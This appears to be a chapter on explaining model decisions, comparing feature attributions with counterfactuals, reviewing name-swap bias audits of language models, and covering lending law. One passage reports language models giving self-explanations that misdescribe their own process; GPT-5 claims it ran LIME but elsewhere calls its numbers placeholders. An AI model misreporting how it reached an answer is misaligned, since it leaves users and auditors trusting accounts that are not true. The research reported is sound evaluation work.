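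Warren and colleagues measured how well people understood the app, not what they believed about the world. A causal reading would have been mostly right anyway, because the app's formula uses factors that affect blood alcohol, such as how much a person drinks. With practice, people got better at judging the effect of gender and of a full or empty stomach, but not of units of alcohol, weight or drinking time. This could be a problem for recourse, because loan advice is often about amounts, such as how much debt to pay off.

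### Reading advice into an attribution

People can make a similar mistake with feature attributions, even though attributions do not mention any change. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Three used the attributions to decide what the applicant should change. One reasoned that if a feature had contributed negatively, its value must be too low and the applicant should raise it. An attribution alone cannot show that the value is too low, as we saw with the lenders that reward or penalize a longer credit history.

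People overinterpreted the counterfactuals too. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest successful change had mattered most to the original score. But a feature can appear there because it is easy to change, even when another feature lowered the score more.

The interviewees also saw individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the model's output for one person changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. These curves are suited to showing what would happen if a feature increased, but all nine interviewees also used them to judge which features had mattered most. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes. People tended to choose a favorite explanation and treat any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation.

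Xuan and colleagues then tested a remedy on 316 people, using attributions and ICE curves but not counterfactuals. One group saw only the explanation with a brief description. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer what they had asked. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that could answer it. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot, in which the right response to six of the ten questions was that the explanation did not contain the answer. These are the shares of those six questions that people got right:

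| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot pointed out limits | Chatbot also gave a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People probably didn't raise these scores just by answering "cannot tell" more often, because that should have made them less accurate on the four questions that the explanation did answer. With attributions, their accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% in both chatbot groups. The chatbot groups also spent longer with the explanations, which may account for some of the improvement.

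More than three-quarters of the questions people asked the chatbot went beyond the information in their explanation. Among people who had been shown an attribution, the most common of these questions was what the applicant should change.

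## What do the two local methods show together?

Attributions assign two-thirds of the applicant's denial to her default. But one of her two counterfactual explanations keeps the default and removes high debt and short history, whose attributions add up to only a third. Both results are correct, and necessity and sufficiency explain why they are compatible. A flag is necessary for her denial if removing it gets her the loan. It is sufficient if having it means she is denied whatever the other flags are.

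Her default is necessary for the denial but not sufficient, because the lender denies only applicants with a default and at least one other flag. High debt and short history are jointly necessary, though neither is necessary or sufficient alone. A default plus either of them is sufficient.

### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, turn these concepts into scores. They start from the theory of actual causation, which deals with the causes of a particular event, and treat the model's output as the event:

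- A feature value is an *actual cause* of the output if, under some setting of the other features, the output occurs with this value and changes without it.
- It is a *but-for cause* if this holds with the other features as they really are.
- An *ideal explanation* is a smallest set of feature values that always secures the output and always includes an actual cause of it.

Their example uses the original lender's rule with every number divided by ten. All three flags are actual causes of the applicant's denial. High debt qualifies because it would decide the outcome if her credit history were long. Only the default is a but-for cause by itself. The default with high debt is an ideal explanation, and so is the default with short history.

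Real models rarely have explanations this clean, so Mothilal and colleagues measure how often each condition holds:

- necessity: α = P(changing the feature changes the output | the feature has this value and the output occurred)
- sufficiency: β = P(the output occurs | someone sets the feature to this value)

This version of α counts but-for causes. For the lender's pool, in which 20% of applicants have a default and half have each of the other flags, the scores are:

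| Flags | Would removing them get this applicant the loan? | Necessity (α) | Sufficiency (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| High debt | No | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Short history | No | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| High debt and short history | Yes | 1 | 0.20 |
| Default and high debt | Yes | 1 | 1 |

High debt has a necessity of 0.50 because half of the denied applicants with high debt have a long history and would get the loan without the debt, but this applicant isn't one of them. Researchers use these scores to judge explanations of single decisions, even though the scores are averages over many cases.

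Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations focus on necessity while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency, but the lender's figures suggest that the two kinds of explanation are more closely related. The average effect of high debt on denial is 0.10, and LIME estimates an effect of this kind among cases near the instance. Dividing 0.10 by the sufficiency of high debt, 0.20, gives its necessity score of 0.50. Both the average effect and the necessity score depend on the cases in which high debt tips the decision, but the necessity score measures them as a share of the denials. This relation holds because no flag helps an applicant.

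### Are the top features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal and colleagues took 200 cases from each of four datasets and tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. To measure necessity, they let a program change only one top feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let the program change all the others, and recorded how much its success rate fell.

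| Dataset | Features | Necessity of the top three features | Sufficiency of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | Each lower than for the remaining features together | Near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Almost 100% for LIME's top feature if the program needs only one counterfactual | Below 20% in the main test |
| German-Credit | 20 | Never above 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |
| Hospital admissions | 222 | LIME's third feature almost twice as high as its first or second | Near 0 |

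LendingClub is an exception because the company's own loan grade, which already combines several facts about the borrower, dominates the predictions.

Both tests are strict. On German-Credit, the researchers compare one top feature with 17 other features that the program may change together. They also ask for up to eight different counterfactuals per case. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so its necessity can't exceed 1/8 when they ask for eight. In the sufficiency test, the program can hold the original lender's default flag fixed and still get the applicant approved by removing the other two flags. Her default would therefore score 0, although it leads to denial for 75% of the pool. The results show that a top-ranked feature often can't change or secure a decision alone, but they don't show that LIME and SHAP ranked the features wrongly.

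SHAP was also at a disadvantage because, to save time, the researchers compared each case with a single artificial case made of median values. In their small two-feature example, this shortcut gives the second feature a score of 0, while using the full data gives it 0.28.

Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often they changed in the counterfactuals. On German-Credit, the rankings from DiCE, a program that looks for varied counterfactuals, had a correlation below 0.25, and sometimes negative, with those from LIME or SHAP. The two features that DiCE changed most often were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking.

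The two feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, also disagreed with each other. Their results matched closely on the two datasets with eight features but hardly at all on the hospital data. On that data, LIME gave little weight to demographic features such as race and gender, while SHAP and DiCE both gave them more. An auditor who used only LIME might therefore have judged the model fair.

Counting the changes also discards the main advantage of counterfactuals. Each of the applicant's three flags appears in exactly one of her two explanations, so each would score 1/2. These scores don't show that removing the default alone is enough, while the other two flags must be removed together.

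### Finding the smallest sufficient sets

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, keep the combinations. Their method, LENS, looks for the smallest sets of features that secure an output with at least a chosen probability τ:

1. Draw sample cases from a chosen population, with different sets of features held at the instance's values.
2. Sort the candidate sets by preference, for example with smaller sets first.
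3. Skip any set that contains one already accepted.
4. Estimate the sufficiency of each remaining set as the share of its cases that get the output, and accept the set if this share reaches τ.
5. Report the accepted sets, along with the share of all cases with the output that they cover.

With τ = 0.9, the original lender's denial has two such sets: the default with high debt, and the default with short history. With τ = 0.7, the default alone is enough. For both values of τ, the accepted sets cover every denial.

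LENS can also find the smallest changes that secure the opposite output, which for the applicant are her two counterfactual explanations. Any change that gets her the loan must remove at least one flag from every set that secures the denial, since otherwise the denial would stand. The default is in both sets, so removing it is enough. High debt is in only one set and short history is only in the other, so both must be removed if the default stays.

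Shapley values are also calculated from sufficiency, because the value v(S) of a set of features S is its sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a set raises that set's sufficiency. LENS reports the individual sets instead of this average.

"Necessity" has more than one meaning here. Watson and colleagues define it as the share of cases with the output that have the feature. By that definition, high debt has a necessity of 2/3, since two-thirds of denied applicants have it. Mothilal and colleagues' necessity score for high debt is 1/2, and for this applicant alone, high debt was not necessary for the denial.

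In one test, a model wrongly classified the text "read book forget movie" as a positive film review. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient for this result, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made the prediction negative. Watson and colleagues report that LENS's sets were more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size from one to nine features. This was bound to happen, because they picked the most sufficient set of each size and then compared the sets on sufficiency.

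LENS's main limitation is that it checks every combination of features, which soon becomes impossible as features are added. The researchers reduced emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. They argue that people couldn't use explanations with many more parts anyway.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines sufficiency and necessity in one measure with an adjustable balance between them. Changing the balance revealed important features that either criterion alone would have missed.

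### One attribution, two rules

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that attributions cannot explain decisions, even when an analyst computes them for the decision rather than the score behind it. In one of their examples, a simulated lender uses real LendingClub data and denies loans to applicants with a default risk above 23%. One applicant can change only the loan amount and her income. Changing either would get her the loan, and each has an attribution of 0.5. If the lender lowered its limit by 2.5 percentage points, she would have to change both, but the attributions would still be 0.5 each.

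The same can happen to the original lender's applicant. Suppose lender D denies everyone with a default, and also everyone with both high debt and a short history:

| | Original lender | Lender D |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions to default, high debt and short history | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Smallest sets that secure the denial | Default + high debt; default + short history | Default; high debt + short history |
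| Smallest sets whose removal gets her the loan | Default; high debt + short history | Default + high debt; default + short history |

Removing the default gets her a loan from the original lender but not from lender D, where her other two flags still lead to a denial. She couldn't distinguish the two lenders by their attributions, which average over the orders in which the flags are added and so lose the difference between "either" and "both".

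This seems to me a decisive argument against using attributions alone to explain a yes-or-no decision. It isn't an argument against attributions for scores, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that SHAP has real advantages for explaining predictions. In fact, one of their own examples shows why someone might need it. A model computes the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

from three yes-or-no features and says yes if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the largest value but no influence on the decision, because either of the others is enough for a yes.

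Now suppose the score is the size of a loan in thousands of dollars. The third feature matters a lot, because removing it cuts the loan from $22,000 to $2,000. But the counterfactual explanation of the yes decision would omit it, since that explanation contains only the first two features. The borrower can't account for the $22,000 by removing one feature at a time either, because the three reductions of $11,000, $11,000 and $20,000 add up to $42,000. To divide the $22,000 among the features, she needs a rule such as Shapley values.

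Watson and colleagues argue that people usually want to know why a score is below some threshold, such as 700, rather than why it has its exact value. This claim applies better to a denied applicant than to this borrower.

### Combining the two methods

Some recent methods compute attributions from the search for counterfactuals. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) generates 50 changed inputs that get a different decision and 50 that don't. For each feature, it estimates the distribution of values in each group. The feature's importance is 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

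On a diabetes dataset with eight features, CID's four most important features overlapped with SHAP's by 57% on average, while LIME's and SHAP's overlapped by 84%. Two random lists of four would overlap by 50% on average. Conti and colleagues call CID's results complementary, but judging by the overlap alone, they could also be noise.

A further test gives some evidence that they aren't. When the researchers replaced features with their average values in order of importance, the model's predicted probability fell by an average of 0.54 with CID's order and 0.13 with SHAP's. On a heart disease dataset, CID only tied with LIME. Their scores were about 1.8, which doesn't fit the paper's formula because an average difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. CID also works only with numerical features.

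*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) records the model's gradients at every step of the counterfactual search and averages them to get each feature's importance. Its most important feature matched SHAP's on all three datasets tested. On credit approvals, that feature was "prior default". The search failed to find a counterfactual when prior default was held fixed, whereas holding debt fixed made almost no difference.

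The counterfactuals also revealed an odd result that the importance scores couldn't. In the example that Sanderson and colleagues print, a rejected applicant has no prior default, and all five changed versions that win approval add one. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the model may have learned something inconsistent or that other features compensate. The feature could also be mislabeled. Whatever the cause, a developer would want to investigate, but a chart that ranked prior default first would have looked sensible and given no reason to.

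### Is disagreement a sign of error?

When an attribution and a counterfactual point to different features, an analyst can first check that the counterfactual is valid and the attribution is stable. If either check fails, there is an error to fix. If both pass, the disagreement gives information about the model. A feature can have a large attribution even though removing it doesn't change the decision, as with the default at lender D, because the other features are enough to produce the same decision. A feature with a small attribution that appears in a counterfactual may be enough to change a close decision, or may have an effect only in combination with other features.

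A language model that writes its own explanations may not have computed either one. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models whether pairs of database records described the same thing, such as the same camera. Each model also had to score the importance of every part of the records and give a counterfactual. The researchers then calculated what share of the total importance fell on the parts that the counterfactual changed. The ranges below cover three styles of prompt:

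| Model | Scores for whole fields | Scores for single words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06–0.34 | 0.05–0.24 |

The paper's text describes Claude's explanations as agreeing more than those of the other two models, which contradicts these figures.

The level of agreement doesn't prove an explanation right or wrong. By this measure, the applicant's two counterfactuals would score 2/3 and 1/3, though both are valid. When the researchers asked how the models had produced their answers, GPT-5 and Claude described changing the field with the highest importance score first. If they did, their counterfactuals would agree with their scores even if the scores were made up. GPT-5 often wrote that it had run LIME, but in some answers it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

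Testing the explanations on the models gives better evidence of error. When whole fields could change, the models' own counterfactuals changed the models' answers in 63% to 81% of cases on average, compared with 82% to 100% for methods that search by rerunning the model. Removing the parts that the models identified as important also reduced accuracy less than removing the parts that those methods identified.

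Teofili and colleagues used the unreliable explanations to narrow the search. Their hybrid method, ELLMER, searches only the parts that a model's explanations most often list as important. The results were almost as reliable as those of a full search, and the model processed only a tenth to a hundredth as much text.

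## What do population-level metrics show and hide?

Rerunning a model can show that it would have rejected one applicant whatever her name was, but not whether it tends to reject people with names like hers. The effect of a name on one yes-or-no decision is −1, 0 or 1, and a single −1 could be an isolated case or one of thousands. Researchers have to repeat the comparison over many cases to learn whether a model treats a group differently, by how much, and how certain the answer is.

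### Changing the names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models this way. For each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models assessed one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

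Only pairs with different answers affect the gap between the groups. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N is the number of all pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / N

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation is a single model.

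The standard error of the gap is about √(b + c) / N. For GPT-3.5-turbo that is 0.16 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.4. With 100 pairs and the same rates, the margin of error would be almost 5 points either way, too wide to detect the gap. Tests of human employers need large samples too. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) calculated that it needed at least 10,612 applications to detect the differences it was designed to find, and used 36,880.

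### When effects cancel

Suppose an auditor swaps the names on 1,000 applications, and this turns 100 rejections into approvals and 100 approvals into rejections. The average effect is 0, although 20% of the decisions changed. The drug that might save 10% of patients and kill another 10% also had an average effect of 0, but here the auditor can run both versions of every application and count the changes.

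If δᵢ is the effect of the swap on applicant i, there are several ways to summarize the results:

| Measure | Value here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average: the mean of δᵢ | 0 | Effects that cancel |
| Average absolute effect: the mean size of δᵢ, ignoring its sign | 0.20 | Who gains and who loses |
| Share of changed decisions | 20% | The same, and any change in a score that does not cross the threshold |
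| Subgroup effects: the signed average within each subgroup | Depends on the subgroups | Effects that cancel within a subgroup |

For yes-or-no decisions, the average absolute effect equals the share of changed decisions, but the two differ for scores. If a swap lowers everyone's score by 2 points without pushing anyone below the threshold, the average absolute effect is 2 but no decisions change.

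If all 100 gains are among 500 applicants for warehouse jobs and all 100 losses are among 500 applicants for office jobs, the subgroup effects are +20 and −20 points. If the gains and losses are evenly mixed, each subgroup also averages 0. Splitting the data further makes each subgroup smaller, so some will show large differences by chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a "no-power zone", in which a subgroup is too small for any test to detect unfairness.

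Gao and colleagues' counts show how far the measures can diverge in practice:

| Model | Gap in points (+ favors White names) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but these differences favored each group almost equally often, leaving little gap between the groups. Its figures should be read with some caution because it said yes to 13% of candidates in this test and 45% in a companion test of gender, and the paper does not explain why. GPT-5.4-mini has a smaller gap than Gemma-4-31B but changed its answer three times as often. The gap is the right measure for someone who suspects that a model disadvantages a group,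 but an applicant who objects that her name should not have mattered at all would care more about the share of changed decisions.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

A count of changed decisions can include changes the name didn't cause, because a model may change its answer even when the name stays the same. Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and treated every answer as deterministic. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites studies in which models gave different answers to the same prompt even at such settings. It also cites a study in which a clinical AI agent at ordinary settings changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs, ranging from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. If swapping a patient's race changes 8% of decisions in a system like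 that, race may not have caused any of the changes.

Random changes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel in the signed average but add up in the share of changed decisions. Suppose a model says yes to an applicant with probability p under one name and q under the other, and each run is independent. Then the probability of different answers under the two names is

(average probability of different answers under the same name) + (p − q)²

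If the name raises her chance from 50% to 60%, two runs with different names disagree 50% of the time, compared with an average of 49% for two runs with the same name. The 10-point bias adds only 1 point to the share of changed decisions, but the signed average shows all 10. A count of changed decisions can therefore miss a consistent bias in a model with a lot of randomness.

A comparison of several groups needs a different allowance for noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared average scores for six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest groups by the typical difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a model with no bias would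 have produced a ratio nearly as high.

With this corrected, they found four hiring tests in which the groups differed consistently and White men's names scored lowest. The differences were at most 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between runs, too small to detect from the spread alone. In two other tests the spread was wide but the groups had no consistent order.

A change to a system can also improve the average while making individual decisions less stable. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), older language models summarized each résumé under eight different names, and another model then scored the candidates. When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés directly, some groups consistently did better than others. When it saw only the sentence of the summary that assessed the candidate's fit, the group differences disappeared, but the share of name pairs on opposite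 sides of the hiring threshold rose from 5.6% to 8.8%.

An audit of group averages would show that as an improvement. But names were probably not the only cause of the instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the assessment, rerunning the model with the same name did too. An employer could therefore find most of these cases by running each résumé twice, without knowing anyone's race, and have a person review them.

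### When an audit finds nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated, approved or ranked hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

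That result is informative because the test would probably have detected a difference of about 0.5 points. The triage rankings are less informative, because the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect was 0.23 positions, over three times the largest disparity that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for rankings. The researchers also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test their method. It measured a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but for a disparity of 0.05 the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17.

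Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain treatment, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction. But a smaller study in the same paper could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so they say only that they detected no difference, not that there is none. The choice of model and settings mattered far more, with the same White male patient getting the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. We can therefore learn little about one configuration by auditing another.

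An audit can also find no difference because the model did not detect the cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested whether models could guess a user's race from prompts containing Black names. GPT-5.2 guessed correctly between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time, and LLaMA-3.1 between 4.7% and 11.2%. In Morla and colleagues' own check, the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but they also conveyed social class, so a difference between names may be a response to class. Finding no difference means little unless the auditor has checked that the model detects the cue.

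### Can local explanations be added up?

Many analysts rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of a feature's Shapley values across cases, ignoring their signs. This average describes many cases, but it is not an average effect.

In the original lender's pool, the Shapley values for high debt average exactly 0 because each one compares an applicant with that same pool. Their absolute values average 0.05, half the high-debt flag's average effect of 0.10. If 90% of applicants had high debt instead of 50%, the mean absolute value would fall to 0.018 because debt would distinguish few applicants from the rest, but the flag's average effect would still be 0.10.

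Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that the mean absolute value can even be 0 for a feature that the model uses. A lender with three equally common kinds of applicant shows how. The scores in parentheses are for combinations that no applicant has:

| | No mortgage | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| No credit history | 0 | (2) |
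| Short credit history | 1 | (−3) |
| Long credit history | (0) | 0 |

Among applicants without a mortgage, a short history scores 1 point more than no history, so the model uses credit history. Yet for the applicant with a short history, the Shapley value of credit history is zero. Filling in her history first lowers the expected score from 1/3 to −1/3, while filling it in last raises the score from 1/3 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The same happens for the other two kinds of applicant, and in each case the cancellation depends on scores for people who do not exist.

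Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values, so that the unusual combinations are explained too. They prove that a feature is safe to discard if its mean absolute value is then close to 0. But a high value does not mean the feature must be kept, because it could come entirely from combinations that never occur.

Analysts can also combine counterfactual explanations. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) counts how often counterfactuals change each feature, as Mothilal and colleagues did, but also does so for groups of similar cases. In a test on a model that predicts the severity of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa, weather ranked sixth of nine features overall but first for a group of accidents in the rain. This illustrates what an overall ranking can hide, but each group contained only five accidents, so it is weak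 evidence about accidents. The counts also depend on which changes the search program tends to select, and they do not measure how much any change would alter the prediction.

Local explanations can still help answer questions about groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model that favors one group through one feature and penalizes it through another, so that both groups have the same approval rate. To detect this, an auditor trains a second model to guess each person's group from the Shapley values alone. If the second model beats chance, the thesis concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. However, if men and women have different incomes, the second model may be able to guess gender from the Shapley values for income, even when the first model treats equal incomes equally. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate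 further.

Local explanations can also be made to look harmless. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that counterfactual explanations can hide a model's unfairness, so these explanations cannot replace a test on groups.

### The Causal Attribution Score

SHAP values divide a prediction. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, propose a score that divides the effect of real actions instead. An analyst first lists the actions, such as debt relief and financial advice, and estimates the expected outcome for a given kind of person under every combination of them. The Shapley formula then gives each action j a share φⱼ of the total effect, in the outcome's own units. The local Causal Attribution Score is

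local CASⱼ = |φⱼ| / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_q|)

There are two global versions, which can rank the same actions differently. Suppose a bank offers both kinds of help to 100 borrowers, and each kind works independently of the other:

| Borrowers | Gain from advice | Gain from debt relief | Local score for advice | Local score for debt relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $80 | $20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1 |

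The average of the local scores is 0.72 for advice and 0.28 for debt relief, so advice is the more important action for a typical borrower. But debt relief gains borrowers more on average, $118 compared with $72 for advice. If the global score is each action's share of the total effect, debt relief gets 0.62 and advice 0.38. Neither ranking shows that advice would do nothing for the ten borrowers in the second row. The scores also leave out direction, so an action that cost people $80 would score as high as one that gained them $80. Georgiades and Varnava provide a signed version and warn against choosing actions by the score alone.

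In simulations where the true effects were known, the local scores had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.173 when each action was assessed separately. This advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact.

For real data, they used a variant called Feature-CAS, which is meant to explain why a treatment's effect differs from person to person. It applies SHAP to a model of the estimated effect instead of a model of the outcome. In one dataset of 9,915 people, the treatment is eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan and the outcome is their financial assets. In the other, of 5,099 unemployed people in Pennsylvania, the treatment is a bonus for finding work and the outcome is how long they stayed unemployed.

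| Dataset | Top two features for predicting the outcome | Top two features for explaining differences in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 401(k) | Income, having an individual retirement account | Income, age |
| Pennsylvania | Being under 35, being Black | Being a woman, having exactly one dependent |

Owning an individual retirement account fell from second place to seventh. Owning one is a sign that a person saves, so it makes sense that it predicts wealth without explaining much about who benefits from a 401(k). In Pennsylvania, having one dependent rose from 13th place to second.

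Both analyses used SHAP, so these shifts show that predicting an outcome and explaining an effect are different questions. The Pennsylvania ranking is uncertain. The three highest scores were between 0.11 and 0.12, with overlapping intervals. When the researchers repeated the analysis five times, the estimated effect for one typical person averaged −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the ranking may partly reflect noise.

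### Counterfactual explainability

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, propose a population measure in which opposite effects do not cancel. The idea comes from twin studies. Imagine that a person has a twin who grows up in exactly the same environment but has a fresh random draw of genes. The more the twins differ, the more genes explain. For any cause, the measure is

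ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y))

where Y is the outcome and Y′ is the outcome after that cause has taken a new random value and all other influences have stayed the same. If the cause never matters, ξ is 0. If the two outcomes are completely uncorrelated, ξ is 1.

Suppose a coin flip decides which name each of the 1,000 applicants has, and the model approves half of all applications. A second coin flip changes the name half the time, and 20% of those changes alter the decision, so 10% of all decisions differ. This gives ξ = 0.10 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.2, even though the average effect is 0.

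ξ depends on the causal graph. Let Y = W₁ × W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. If neither affects the other, changing W₁ always reverses the outcome, and ξ for W₁ is 1. But if W₂ is the product of W₁ and a separate coin flip, then Y = W₁ × W₁ × flip, which equals the flip, and ξ for W₁ is 0. The data would look identical in both cases.

Even the right graph is not always enough to estimate ξ, because ξ compares two outcomes for the same person, and nobody can observe both outside a computer. Gao and Zhao therefore assume *comonotonicity*, meaning that people would keep the same rank whatever the cause's value. Someone who would be among the highest earners with little schooling would also be among the highest earners with a lot. In the trial where 10% of patients died with the drug and 10% without it, this assumption implies that the drug affected no one. So although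 ξ can register opposite effects on different people, the assumption needed to estimate it from real data can rule them out.

By this measure, sex, race and education together explained 10% to 15% of the variation in US incomes (on a logarithmic scale) in most age groups in 1994 and 2018. Education explained the most, and race explained little or nothing. Race could still have had a large effect on the people it affected, because a penalty of half a standard deviation on a tenth of all workers would explain only about 2% of the variation.

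### When is an average effect valid?

An auditor can choose which name goes on each application, but the applications given to each group must be comparable. Vohra and Ravikiran found that those in one of their own side tests were not. Their program had put Black names on weaker applications, which scored 2.96 on average under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. With reworded instructions, one model comparison seemed to show a 0.32-point penalty for Black names, but the penalty shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

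For a question about the world, random assignment is the safest way to get comparable groups. The Pennsylvania experiment assigned the bonus at random, so people with and without it should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Eligibility for a 401(k), however, depends on a person's employer, and people who want to save may look for employers that offer one. An estimate of how eligibility affects savings is then valid only if income, age and the other recorded facts account for everything that affects both. Researchers can defend that assumption with a causal graph, but they cannot confirm it from the data.

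There must also be similar people in both groups. Georgiades and Varnava use a method that predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment, then corrects the predictions using its errors on real outcomes. It divides each person's error by the probability of similar people being in that person's group. If only 2% of people similar to an eligible person are eligible, that person's error is multiplied by 50, so one unusual saver can shift the average.

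## When does the law ask for one person's reasons, and when for a test of a group?

Lenders may have to answer both kinds of question. A rejected applicant may have a right to know why the lender turned her down, which concerns one case. A regulator may want to know whether a lender's policy shuts out one racial group more than another, which concerns a population. The main US and EU laws mention neither feature attributions nor counterfactual explanations, so lawyers have to work out whether either would be enough:

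| Law | What the lender must provide | Is an attribution enough? | Is a counterfactual enough? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to give reasons | The principal reasons for one denial | Yes, if it identifies the factors the lender really scored | Probably, if it leads to similar reasons | In force |
| US disparate-impact test | A justification for a policy that hurts one group more | No | No | No longer in the federal credit rules, but still in housing law and some state law |
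| EU data protection law | Meaningful information about an automated decision | Only with a plain explanation | Possibly | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps in part | Perhaps in part | Probably of no use to loan applicants before December 2, 2027 |

### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Under the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that denies credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. A lender can't just say that her score was too low.

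According to a 1970s Senate report quoted in a court opinion on Law.co, this duty is meant to help applicants learn where their credit is weak and correct mistakes. A list of factors works well for correcting mistakes, because someone who has never defaulted will notice if the lender cites a default. It is less useful for learning where credit is weak, because it doesn't show how much would have to change.

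The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender that scored the age of an applicant's car must say so if that was a principal reason, even if the connection with repayment is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

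A lender with a complicated model can turn attributions into reasons by dropping the features that helped the applicant, ranking the rest, and replacing the top few with standard phrases. The ranking depends on the baseline, and the commentary allows two. The lender may compare the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Here is what each comparison gives for the original lender's applicant, where points count against her:

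| Flag | Her points | Average among barely approved applicants | Difference | Average among all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| High debt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
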